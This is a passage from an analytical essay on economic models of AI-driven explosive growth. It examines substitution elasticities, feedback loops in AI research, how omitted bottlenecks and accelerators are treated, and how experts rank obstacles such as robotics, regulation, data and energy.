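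The two economists also made some allowance for a break with the past. The January version included a run in which AI raises research productivity once, by 25%. With that boost, income in 2040 was 22% above its old trend instead of 4%. In March they added the computer scenario. They regard their two March calibrations as extremes and think reality is likely to be a mix. Coey's objection is strongest here, because the computer industry's record predates AI that can do research and so doesn't set an upper limit on what AI might do.

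### A warning from climate economics

Economists have long argued about models whose answers depend on parameters that nobody can measure well, such as the climate-economy models used to estimate the social cost of carbon. This is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments have used these estimates to decide how strict regulations should be.

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, called economic models of climate change "close to useless" for policy. One well-known study had put the cost of carbon emissions at about $11 a ton and another at more than $200, largely because they gave different weight to harm in the distant future. He also objected that modellers had no theory or data on how much damage very high temperatures would do, so they chose a convenient equation. In his view, the detailed results gave a false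 impression of precision, and a modeller could get almost any answer by choosing suitable inputs.

Growth models are open to the same criticism. Like the damage from extreme warming, the share of tasks that machines will never do determines the long-run result, and no data exist for it. There is more evidence on the value of σ. Economists have estimated something close to it many times, although always in economies where people did most of the work.

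Defenders of climate models reply that governments have to make decisions anyway. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reviewed the American experience and argued for improving the models and updating them regularly instead of abandoning them. Pindyck would rely more on expert opinion about the chance of a catastrophe. But experts must also weigh the distant future and guess at extreme damage, and it is harder to see how they did it. With a model, a reader can change one number and see how the result changes. Pindyck, for example, could trace the gap between $11 and $200 to particular assumptions.

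This defence works only if modellers publish the results for other inputs. Jones and Tonetti do so for the past. They estimate in their March paper that if automation had stopped in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 57% of its productivity growth with σ = 0.1 and 87% with σ = 0.3. With σ = 0.5 the loss exceeds 100%, because everything else would have lowered productivity. Automation accounts for most of the growth in all three cases, so the historical conclusion is fairly secure. Jones and Tonetti publish no such table for growth in 2075 or for Φ, where σ matters much more.

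### What range to publish

The evidence supports publishing results for every elasticity between tasks (σ) from about 0.1 to 0.7. The upper end is the highest recent estimate that Jones and Tonetti cite, and the lower end allows for the possibility that even the lowest estimates are upper limits. An extra run at σ = 0.87 would cover the top of GATE's range. A σ of 0.1 to 0.7 corresponds to −9 to −0.43 on GATE's ρ scale. The modeller should report both scales, because equal steps on one are very unequal on the other.

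At each value of σ, the modeller should refit the other parameters to the historical data, since a different σ implies a different rate of past machine progress. The modeller should also vary the uncertain inputs together. Four values of σ, three automation rates (0.5, 1 and 1.5 times ChatGPT's estimate) and four permanent human shares (0%, 1%, 3% and 10%) make 48 runs, which a model of this size can handle easily. For research, results for σ values of 0, 1 and 2.5 would cover both of Whitfill and Wu's answers.

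Besides the forecasts, the most useful number to publish is the value of σ at which the conclusion changes. In the weak-links model, if past patterns continue and the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, that value is about 0.32 by the paper's own rule of thumb. Readers can then compare it with their own estimate of σ and see why the model's growth settles at a finite rate if σ is 0.2 but explodes if it is 0.5.

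## Looking for missing accelerators as well as missing brakes

A modeller can set every bottleneck at the right strength and still make a forecast worse by looking for changes in only one direction. Suppose a model forecasts growth of 30% a year and leaves out ten things. Five are brakes that would each cut growth by a fifth, and five are accelerators that would each raise it by a quarter. One brake and one accelerator cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the complete model would also forecast 30%. A sceptic who finds 30% absurd looks only for brakes, finds all five and ends up with 9.8%. A believer who looks only for accelerators and finds all five ends up with 92%. Each addition is correct, so a referee who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

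### Ten frictions, 3% or 24%

The effect of ten frictions that each cut growth by a fifth depends on how they combine. If their effects multiply, they reduce explosive growth of 30% to 3.2%, about the recent rate. If only the tightest bottleneck holds output back, growth falls to 24% and the other nine frictions change nothing. The modeller therefore has to defend the rule for combining frictions as well as the frictions themselves.

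Multiplying is correct when each friction reduces what the last one left. In the simplest economy where machines do all the work, growth before wear and tear is the share of output saved times the output of each machine. If nervous investors save a fifth less and slow grid connections leave a fifth of the machines idle, a 30% growth rate falls to 19.2%.

Multiplying the frictions together is a mistake when each one slows a different input. Suppose production uses ten inputs that all grow at 30%, and each of ten frictions slows one of them to 24%. In a standard production function, output then grows at 24%, because its growth rate is a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates. Growth would fall to 3% only if all ten frictions acted on the same flow, one after another. Similarly, three years of permitting, a four-year wait for a transformer and two years of construction take nine years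 in sequence, but four if they can all happen at once.

### Hurdles that depend on one another

The same multiplication can mislead when the numbers are probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying them into a tiny number. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had got through four, Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, while the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

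Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume success at the earlier ones, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid numbers like 95% for fear of sounding overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more careful restatement, adds that a low estimate of the candidate's chances in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver's more likely mistake was to think that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only even odds at the fifth.

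The first error can be very large. Suppose explosive growth has to clear ten hurdles and we give it an 80% chance at each. Multiplying these chances gives an 11% chance of clearing all ten. But our 80% may be an average of two equally likely possibilities, one in which AI is good enough to clear each hurdle 98% of the time and one in which it clears each only 62% of the time. The chance of clearing all ten is then 41%. An economy that had cleared nine would have a 97% chance of clearing the tenth, because its AI would almost certainly be the more capable kind.

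Merely listing obstacles can also change people's estimates. In experiments published in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely a death was to have a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. They also discussed an older experiment in which people were given a list of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated the probability of each. When the experimenters removed several causes from the list, people should have made "all other problems" much more likely, but they raised its probability only a little. A sceptic who names ten bottlenecks will therefore sound more convincing than one who says that something will probably go wrong, even if the second claim covers everything in the first.

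Still, real projects do face many hurdles. A lack of land, chips, power or permits can stop a data centre. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work, and Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages. He also wanted to see more examples of people breaking forecasts into stages, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time. The method is useful as long as the later probabilities take the earlier successes into account.

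Believers can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to an explosion. The research group Forethought, in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives three feedback loops separate odds of sustaining accelerating AI progress. Better software has about a 50% chance of doing so by itself, better chip technology 65%, and greater chip production 80%. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 96.5%. If the same uncertainty about diminishing returns decides all three, it is only 80%. (Forethought argues that the loops are stronger together, which would raise either figure.)

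### What GATE leaves out on the fast side

Epoch AI names two accelerators that its GATE model omits. One is productivity growth outside AI. Technology in rich countries has improved by roughly 1% to 2% a year, and adding 1% would raise growth in GATE's combined run from 12% to about 13%, at least at first. This omission is minor unless AI also speeds up research in medicine, energy and everything else, in which case it could have a larger effect than any of the three brakes.

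The other missing accelerator is AI software that improves itself without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models this loop, in which more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress accelerates if doubling research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. Forethought estimates that efficiency has doubled about every six months, probably outpacing the growth in research effort behind it. Epoch AI uses "software explosion" to mean something much faster, a rise in efficiency of a hundredfold or more within a year. GATE could produce that only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year, so in practice it rules the scenario out.

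An accelerator needs evidence just as a bottleneck does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard software model for treating more efficient AI as equivalent to more researchers, whatever their quality. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, so running more copies of a weak system isn't enough in its model.

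Accelerators can also be double-counted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that past technologies had feedback loops too; for example, better chips run better tools for designing chips. Estimates of returns to research based on the history of chips already include that loop, so adding it separately would count it twice.

It may even be unclear whether an omitted factor would slow growth or speed it up. The same paper lists data among the things that could slow AI research, but *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models data as part of a feedback loop. Businesses generate data as they work, AI systems learn from it and take over more tasks, and the larger economy generates more data. If the economy can also accumulate machines, this loop leads to explosive growth, even when tasks are weak links and extra data brings steeply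 diminishing returns. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may start quickly but always becomes slow, and people keep doing many tasks for a long time. A model that included data only as a brake or only as an accelerator would miss one of these outcomes.

### A model with both

Davidson and colleagues built a model with feedback loops in research, then asked whether bottlenecks would cancel them. In the technological loop, better AI and chips help researchers improve both; in the economic loop, extra output pays for more research and machines. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account of the model, says this means each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

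Applying the condition requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Davidson and colleagues find that if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough for explosive growth.

A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. Suppose 1% more research effort eventually makes chips 5% better, AI software 1% more efficient and other technology a third of 1% better. The first two numbers are illustrative, and the last comes from estimates by Bloom and colleagues. Ordinary capital has its usual exponent of 0.35.

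Now suppose AI does 13.3% of tasks, output rises by 1%, and spending on machines also rises by 1%. Through better chips and software, each 1% of extra AI work leads to another 0.8%, then another 0.64%, and so on, for a total of 5%. This extra work raises output by 0.43% directly and by 0.22% through better general technology, and ordinary capital adds 0.35%. The original 1% rise in output has therefore led to another 1% rise, which is exactly the threshold.

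Leaving out some of the loops raises the threshold a great deal:

| Feedback loops in the rough version | Share of tasks AI must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Production only | 100% |
| Production and general research | 66% |
| The same, plus chip research | 15% |
| The same, plus AI software research | 13% |

Someone who added only accelerators could defend every step in this table with evidence and conclude that an explosion was almost here. Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished slowly. In the full model, automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in final goods production. Growth can be much faster than before even just short of the threshold, since automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run rate. If the economy is only just past the threshold, output may take many decades to explode.

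The six-year singularity comes from a more uneven case, in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. In the rough version, 1% more AI work makes software 1% more efficient and chips 0.25% better, which gives 1.25% more AI work, so the loop speeds up without help from the rest of the economy. If software research yielded half as much, the loop would return only 0.75%. Even after adding the gains from production, general research and ordinary capital, each 1% of output would then return only 0.55%, and growth wouldn't explode. The result therefore depends heavily on how much software research yields, which nobody has measured well.

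Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a larger qualification. Both the 13% and the six years assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out weak links. With weak links, a large increase in AI workers makes each additional one less useful. They call this endogenous dampening and think it matters.

Suppose, in the rough version, that AI still does 13.3% of tasks but now does ten times as much work on each as people do on each of theirs. With GATE's elasticity of 0.61, AI's tasks then earn only 3.3% of all pay for work, and extra AI work adds correspondingly less. The eventual return on each 1% of output becomes:

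| | No weak links | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Production loop only | 0.44% | 0.37% |
| All research loops | 1.0% | 0.39% |

The research loops add 0.56 points without weak links and only 0.02 with them. Seeing this interaction takes all four runs, because weak links look almost harmless when tested only without the research loops, and the loops look almost useless when tested only with weak links already in place.

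Weak links don't settle the question either, because AI can take over new tasks as returns on the old ones shrink. To keep the loops at the threshold in this example, AI would have to do 41% of tasks by the time it did ten times as much work per task as people, 75% at a hundred times and 93% at a thousand times. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, it would have to do 97% at ten times. In Davidson and colleagues' full model, too, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Whether automation will advance that fast is an empirical question, as is whether research runs into the limit on parallel work that Trammell describes.

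### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues for the Club of Rome, is the best-known example of a one-sided search. It used a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. It forecast that if existing trends continued, resources would run short and both industry and population would collapse before 2100.

Meadows and colleagues tested this result. As Creative Computing (1976) recounts, they doubled the stock of resources and assumed that recycling would cut demand to a quarter, but pollution then caused the collapse. When they added pollution control, food production fell. Even with "unlimited" resources, pollution control, better farming and effective birth control, the model eventually broke down. They also said they had made the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, so the conclusion looked very secure.

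However, all these changes were one-time improvements to a system that kept growing. The study assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, they last only 60 years, and doubling the stock adds just 16 more. But if technology also reduces the resources needed for each unit of output by 4% a year, total use stops growing and the original stock lasts the full 250 years.

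In *Models of doom*, Cole (1973) and his colleagues at the University of Sussex made this change, adding continuing technical progress to the model, and avoided the collapse. Researchers at Resources for the Future, an American institute, made a similar complaint in testimony quoted in an encyclopedia entry on *The Limits to Growth*. They said that the study loaded its case by "letting some things grow exponentially and others not", since population, capital and pollution grew exponentially while technology improved only in steps. In 1976, the institute's *Limits to the Growth Debate* praised the Sussex book and criticised the study for ignoring prices, which encourage people to use less of whatever becomes scarce.

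When Meadows and colleagues updated their study, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the dispute to a few lines of algebra. He identified four conditions, including essential natural resources and essential land, any one of which is enough to end growth if technology doesn't improve. Doubling a stock of resources doesn't remove any of them, so run after run predictably ended badly. He then calculated that, with population growing by 1% a year and resource use falling by 0.5%, technical progress of only 0.25% a year would keep living standards rising, well below the historical rate of 1% to 2%.

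But when Nordhaus added technical progress, he also changed the elasticity of substitution to 1, so no input was essential any longer. If resources remained essential and the other numbers stayed the same, output would eventually grow only as fast as technology improved minus the 0.5% decline in resource use. Technology would then have to improve by more than 1.5% a year, a rate in the middle of the historical range, to keep output ahead of population. The optimistic answer would still be possible but far less secure. The 13% threshold in the AI model also depends on combining more technical progress with easy substitution.

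Nordhaus didn't claim to have proved that growth would continue. He thought critics would go too far if they called collapse impossible, and that whether growth would continue depended on facts about substitution and technology that theory couldn't supply.

### When models agree

Meadows and colleagues trusted their result because it held up under so many changes. Philosophers call this kind of test robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins described it in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications give the same answer, the answer probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

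In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend the use of robustness analysis in economics. They distinguish assumptions that describe the mechanism a modeller cares about from those that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when the modeller replaces the second kind, we have more reason to think the mechanism produces it. The test also shows which parts of the model the result needs.

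The method works best when the models' errors are independent. Suppose we give explosive growth a 10% chance and have three models, each of which shows it 80% of the time if it is coming and 20% of the time if it isn't. If all three show it and their errors are independent, our estimate should rise to 88%. If they share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, the second and third add no information, and our estimate should rise only to 31%.

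Economic models usually have a lot in common. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) reply to Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova's objection that models are rarely independent in the required way. Harris (2021) goes further in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, arguing that the kind of independence in the 2010 defence isn't achievable, and that even a more plausible version of the argument fails in most, if not all, cases.

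This objection limits what we can learn from agreement, but disagreement is still informative. When the Sussex group changed one assumption and the collapse disappeared, we could see that the assumption mattered without a theory of independence. A long series of runs that all end in collapse, or all in explosion, is much less informative if none of them changes the assumption that critics dispute.

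Many models of explosive growth assume that machines can eventually do every task. The data model by Farboodi and colleagues reaches explosive growth by a different route, even when weak links strongly limit output, but it isn't fully independent support because it also lets machines replace people perfectly within each task once they have enough data. Its agreement with GATE is good evidence that full automation would lead to explosive growth under many different assumptions, but almost no evidence that full automation will happen. Sceptical models have the same problem when they all reserve some essential tasks for people forever. Growth would settle down in ten such models with ten different frictions, but that would give a critic who expects machines to do those tasks no reason to change their mind.

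## Working out which missing bottlenecks matter most

Critics of explosive growth can name far more bottlenecks than any model could include. Epoch AI's own list of what GATE leaves out includes data, robots, regulation, electricity, chip factories and competition between AI companies, and GATE already has more than forty parameters. A model that included all of these would be nearly impossible to check. It takes much less work to estimate how much each omission could change the result, then add only the bottlenecks that could change it a lot.

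### Five questions to ask in order

A modeller can sort most candidates with five questions:

1. Does the bottleneck act on the mechanism that produces the result?
2. How large a share of costs goes to the scarce input?
3. How hard is that input to replace?
4. How fast can investment relieve the shortage?
5. Does the shortage delay growth or cap it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a "no" to the first is usually enough to set a candidate aside. In GATE, for example, growth explodes because digital workers multiply and take over production. A modeller can confirm this by fixing the number of digital workers and checking that the explosion disappears. A shortage of human scientists would slow improvements in chips and software, but companies could still build more digital workers, so the modeller can leave that bottleneck for later.

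An input's share of costs indicates how much a small shortage of it would reduce output. Losing 10% of an input that accounts for 2% of costs lowers output by about 0.2%. But that share can rise sharply if the input stays fixed while everything else grows. If all other inputs grow tenfold, an input that started with 2% of costs ends up with 8% at GATE's σ of 0.61, and with 81% at σ = 0.3, where it is harder to replace. So a small cost share isn't a good reason to rule out a possible bottleneck that is hard to replace.

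Good estimates of σ rarely exist for a proposed bottleneck, but Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the weak-links model) suggests a quick test in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The test is to find a case where people became vastly better at one important part of a job, and see whether overall progress exploded. In his example, inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly that much, so other parts of the work must be hard to replace.

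A shortage that investment can relieve usually delays growth. Growth is capped only when it depends on something money can't buy. As earlier examples showed, a delay and a cap can look identical for decades.

### If 5% of tasks always need people

Suppose machines become perfect at 95% of tasks and the other 5% always need people. If tasks are the only inputs, the infinite-automation formula that Jones and Tonetti use implies that output rises about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3 and about 100 times at GATE's σ of 0.61. If output grew 30% a year, the smaller gain would take about five years and the larger between 17 and 18.

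After that, growth slows to the rate at which output from the remaining human work grows. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, that rate is 0.5% a year if the number of workers stays constant.

Both gains hold only if people who lose their jobs to machines don't take up the remaining tasks. If they all did, each remaining task would have twenty times as many workers and output would rise another twentyfold, making the gains about 72-fold and 2,000-fold.

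Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move from automated tasks to those that still need people. If 5% of tasks will always need people, they report an 89-fold gain in output when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1/3, which they call conservative, and a 36,000-fold gain when σ is about 0.7, which they find more realistic. Two economists could therefore agree on the 5% and still disagree about the size of the gain by a factor of about 400.

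### Following each feedback loop

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI speeds up research, and research produces better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips.

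The efficiency of AI algorithms and the amount of research behind them both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more research seems to yield about 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. There is almost no evidence on how much each extra point speeds up research, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large that effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive, because 0.065 times 15% is about 1%. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

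Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so the loop returns less than 0.6% for each 1% that goes in. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain.

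Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the average below 9%. They also think the return is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current return.

The comparison with 15% is fragile because it depends on the first step. The estimates of algorithmic progress they review range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for leading models. If progress is tenfold and their other numbers are unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which an estimate of 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of research yields less than the calculation assumes, and the threshold rises.

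For someone ranking bottlenecks, the method shows where each one acts. Anything that halves one step halves the strength of the whole loop. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is not a step in this loop, so it leaves AI research largely alone, though it can prevent better AI from raising world output. (It would weaken a slower loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips.)

The elasticities can also fall as progress continues. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power that process uses to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

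### Changing several numbers at once

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much the result moves. Many modellers change one input at a time, which can hide a serious bottleneck.

Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how to work out which bottlenecks matter most. In the model, AI research accelerates by itself only if two returns are both above 1. The return on efficiency measures how fast research lets the same chips do more work. The return on capability measures how fast it loosens the limit set by tasks that only people can do. His best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

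If we move any one of the model's inputs to the pessimistic end of its range and leave the others alone, the return on capability never falls below about 1.3, and the acceleration continues. But if we set the elasticity between research tasks to 0 and also assume that research contains many more very long tasks, the return falls to about 0.5 and the acceleration stops. When Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, the return on capability was below 1 in 15% of the draws.

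Research accelerated by itself in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. Knowing which inputs cause the uncertainty is more useful. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of it, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs, so changing one input at a time would miss it.

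The limits interact even more strongly in the data model by Farboodi and colleagues. Growth explodes only if the economy accumulates both data and machines, so a modeller who relaxed one limit at a time might conclude that neither mattered much.

Sensitivity analysis can rank only the factors already in the model. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so we can't use his 45% figure to compare them with efficiency. A modeller can test a missing bottleneck by adding a crude stand-in to the random draws, such as a multiplier that cuts research output by 0% to 80%. If the multiplier barely changes the result, there is little reason to model the bottleneck in detail.

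### Measuring the gap before explaining it

Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan, who criticised the central-bank models described earlier, also developed a way to measure missing frictions before modelling them. In *Business Cycle Accounting* (2007), they start with a simple growth model and calculate the "wedges" that would make it reproduce the data. Some wedges work like taxes on labour or investment, and one works like a loss of productivity. They then put the wedges back into the model, separately and in combination, to see which account for a recession.

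Suppose a model implies that a new data centre earns 40% a year, while investors can borrow at 10%. They should keep building until the return falls to 10%. If they stop at 40%, something is acting like a 75% tax on the return. We can measure this wedge without knowing whether it comes from regulation, fear or a shortage of electrical transformers. Any proposed cause has to be large enough to account for it.

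In the US Great Depression and the 1982 recession, the productivity and labour wedges accounted for nearly all of the fall in output, and the investment wedge for very little. Chari and colleagues concluded that economists should spend less effort on frictions that act mainly by raising the cost of investment.

One such gap is between GATE's best plan for AI investment in 2025 and actual spending. The plan is so large partly because people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year for work that AI might take over. Stargate's entire budget, spent in that one year, would have been only a fiftieth of the plan. In Potlogea and Ho's results, a gap of about thirtyfold remains even with the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty added, so whatever GATE is missing must have a far stronger effect than either addition.

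Lawrence Christiano and Joshua Davis made the main criticism of business cycle accounting in 2006. They argued that small changes to the basic model can reverse the conclusion about investment, and that one cause can affect several wedges at once. A banking crisis might make it harder to borrow and also leave factories idle, so part of its effect would appear as lost productivity. The size of a wedge therefore doesn't show how important any particular cause is.

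This criticism applies strongly to GATE. If robots turn out to be very expensive, AI will earn less than GATE assumes, and sensible investors will spend less on it. Investment would then fall short of GATE's prediction, which would look like a problem with investment even though the error was in GATE's account of production. The method is good for showing how much a modeller has left to explain, but not for choosing the explanation.

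### Nine objections and an updated ranking

Erdil and Besiroglu rated nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all human work. They use "unlikely" for a 10% to 33% chance and "very unlikely" for a 1% to 10% chance.

| Objection | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Inputs that can't expand, such as land and energy | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
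| AI too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely |
| Growth that official statistics miss | Unlikely |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Limits set by physics | Very unlikely |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be 9% to 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about even (33% to 66%), because the objections tend to be right or wrong together. For example, several depend on the same low σ.

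A modeller can't add all nine as bottlenecks. The record of earlier technologies is a reason to start with a low probability of explosive growth, and errors in the statistics would hide growth without slowing it. The rest can be regrouped into six candidates, ranked below by how much each could change a forecast of growth above 30% this century. The ranking applies the five questions to each candidate, using evidence up to late 2026.

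| Candidate | Possible effect | Uncertainty | Delay or cap | Where experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work and robots | Very large | Very large | Either | Whether robots will do nearly all of it, and when |
| Regulation and slow adoption | Large | Large | Delay, unless rules are lasting and worldwide | Whether countries can hold back together |
| Data and experiments | Large for AI research, moderate for output | Very large | Mostly delay | Whether clever researchers can manage with little of either |
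| Demand for human service | Moderate | Large | Cap | How much of it people will want, and the value of σ |
| Energy and chips | Moderate, mainly in the next decade or two | Moderate | Delay | How fast supply can grow |
| Natural resources | Small until output is far higher | Moderate | Cap | Whether efficiency can keep up |

The modeller should include any bottleneck that has a large effect and a well-known strength. If the effect is large but nobody knows the strength, the modeller should publish results for several strengths, and measuring that strength better should take priority over adding anything else to the model.

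### Physical work and robots

Physical work matters most because it directly affects production and makes up a large part of the economy. If half of all paid work were physical and machines could never do it, perfectly automating the other half would raise output by only about 35% at σ = 0.3, assuming displaced workers stay idle. That is little more than one year of explosive growth. If those workers all moved into physical jobs, output would rise to 2.7 times its original level, which is less than four years of explosive growth.

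*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows how much depends on whether automating physical work is impossible or just takes a lot of computing power. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking or handling objects is much harder for machines than mathematics or logic. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If physical work needed infinite computing power, people would keep doing it forever.

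Bara's numbers are rough, and his 92-year estimate depends mostly on how fast computing power grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, the wait for physical automation would shrink from 92 years to about 15. Such growth can't last for decades, but it would only need to last about 15 years. On the other hand, Bara treats computing power as the only obstacle, while a robot also needs hands, motors and batteries.

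Even an infinite cost doesn't cap output in Bara's example, because he combines the two kinds of work with σ = 1. Output would grow 30% a year if computing power for cognitive work grew 69% a year, even if people did all the physical work forever. At σ = 0.3, growth would end almost immediately under the same assumption about robots, so the two sides can't settle much by arguing about whether robots will ever do plumbing until they also agree on σ.

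Erdil and Besiroglu call slow robotics a plausible reason for slow automation, but they don't think the delay would be long enough to rule out explosive growth. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is growth of only 12% a year, but over 35 years it is 30%. They think the transition would take about 30 to 40 years at the slowest, so even the slow case is close to the threshold.

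Experts disagree sharply here, as Bayesian Investor's date for robots and Charles Jones's example of self-driving cars showed. Epoch AI left the distinction between physical and cognitive work out of GATE partly because there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks. If σ is near 0.3, a rating of "unlikely" looks too low.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Laws could limit growth without banning AI. If they permanently reserved 5% of tasks for people, such as judging court cases or approving medical treatment, the effect would match the 5% example above. AI that is too unreliable to work without human supervision would also act like an unautomated share of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which such problems leave 25% of tasks with people and σ is 1/3. Output then rises eightfold, and they concede that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

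The rules would have to cover nearly all of the world economy to have this effect on it. Suppose countries with 80% of world output restrict AI and keep growing at 3%, while the rest allow it and grow at 60%. World growth starts at about 14% but passes 30% in the fourth year, because the fast-growing countries make up a larger share of output each year.

History also gives reason to doubt that such rules would hold. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got both out anyway, and the government eventually abandoned the restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, because countries that hold back would give up a military advantage as well as wealth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a deliberate slowdown among the main frictions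 facing advanced AI, but notes that economic pressure and international races might override it.

Recent evidence suggests more resistance than they considered in 2023. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. The three-year total is about a sixth of the sum announced for Stargate. Some of those projects may move elsewhere, so the figure may overstate the lost capacity.

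Adoption has been slow too. The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. This is good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, since a firm can use such a system without reorganising its work around it.

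This evidence supports a rating in the upper part of Erdil and Besiroglu's 10% to 33% range. A much higher rating would be hard to justify without signs that the largest economies could keep the same restrictions for decades.

### Data and experiments

Some research needs particle accelerators, clinical trials or weeks of computing, however smart the researchers are. Benjamin Jones estimates how much this matters using an elasticity of 1/2 between research tasks. Equipment and other non-labour inputs take about a third of research spending. If AI became infinitely good at everything those inputs do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If it could do only half of that work, because laboratories would still need microscopes and buildings, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

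Taking over work from human researchers matters far more. In his model, no level of AI intelligence can make research ten times as fast until AI does roughly half of the research tasks people now do. With infinitely capable AI doing 90% of those tasks, research could go up to 225 times as fast. Pure mathematics and software might get close to full automation, while drug development and particle physics would probably lag far behind.

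The elasticity of 1/2 has better support than most numbers in this debate. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median elasticity close to 1/2. But that study compared teams of people, and a mix of people and AI may behave differently.

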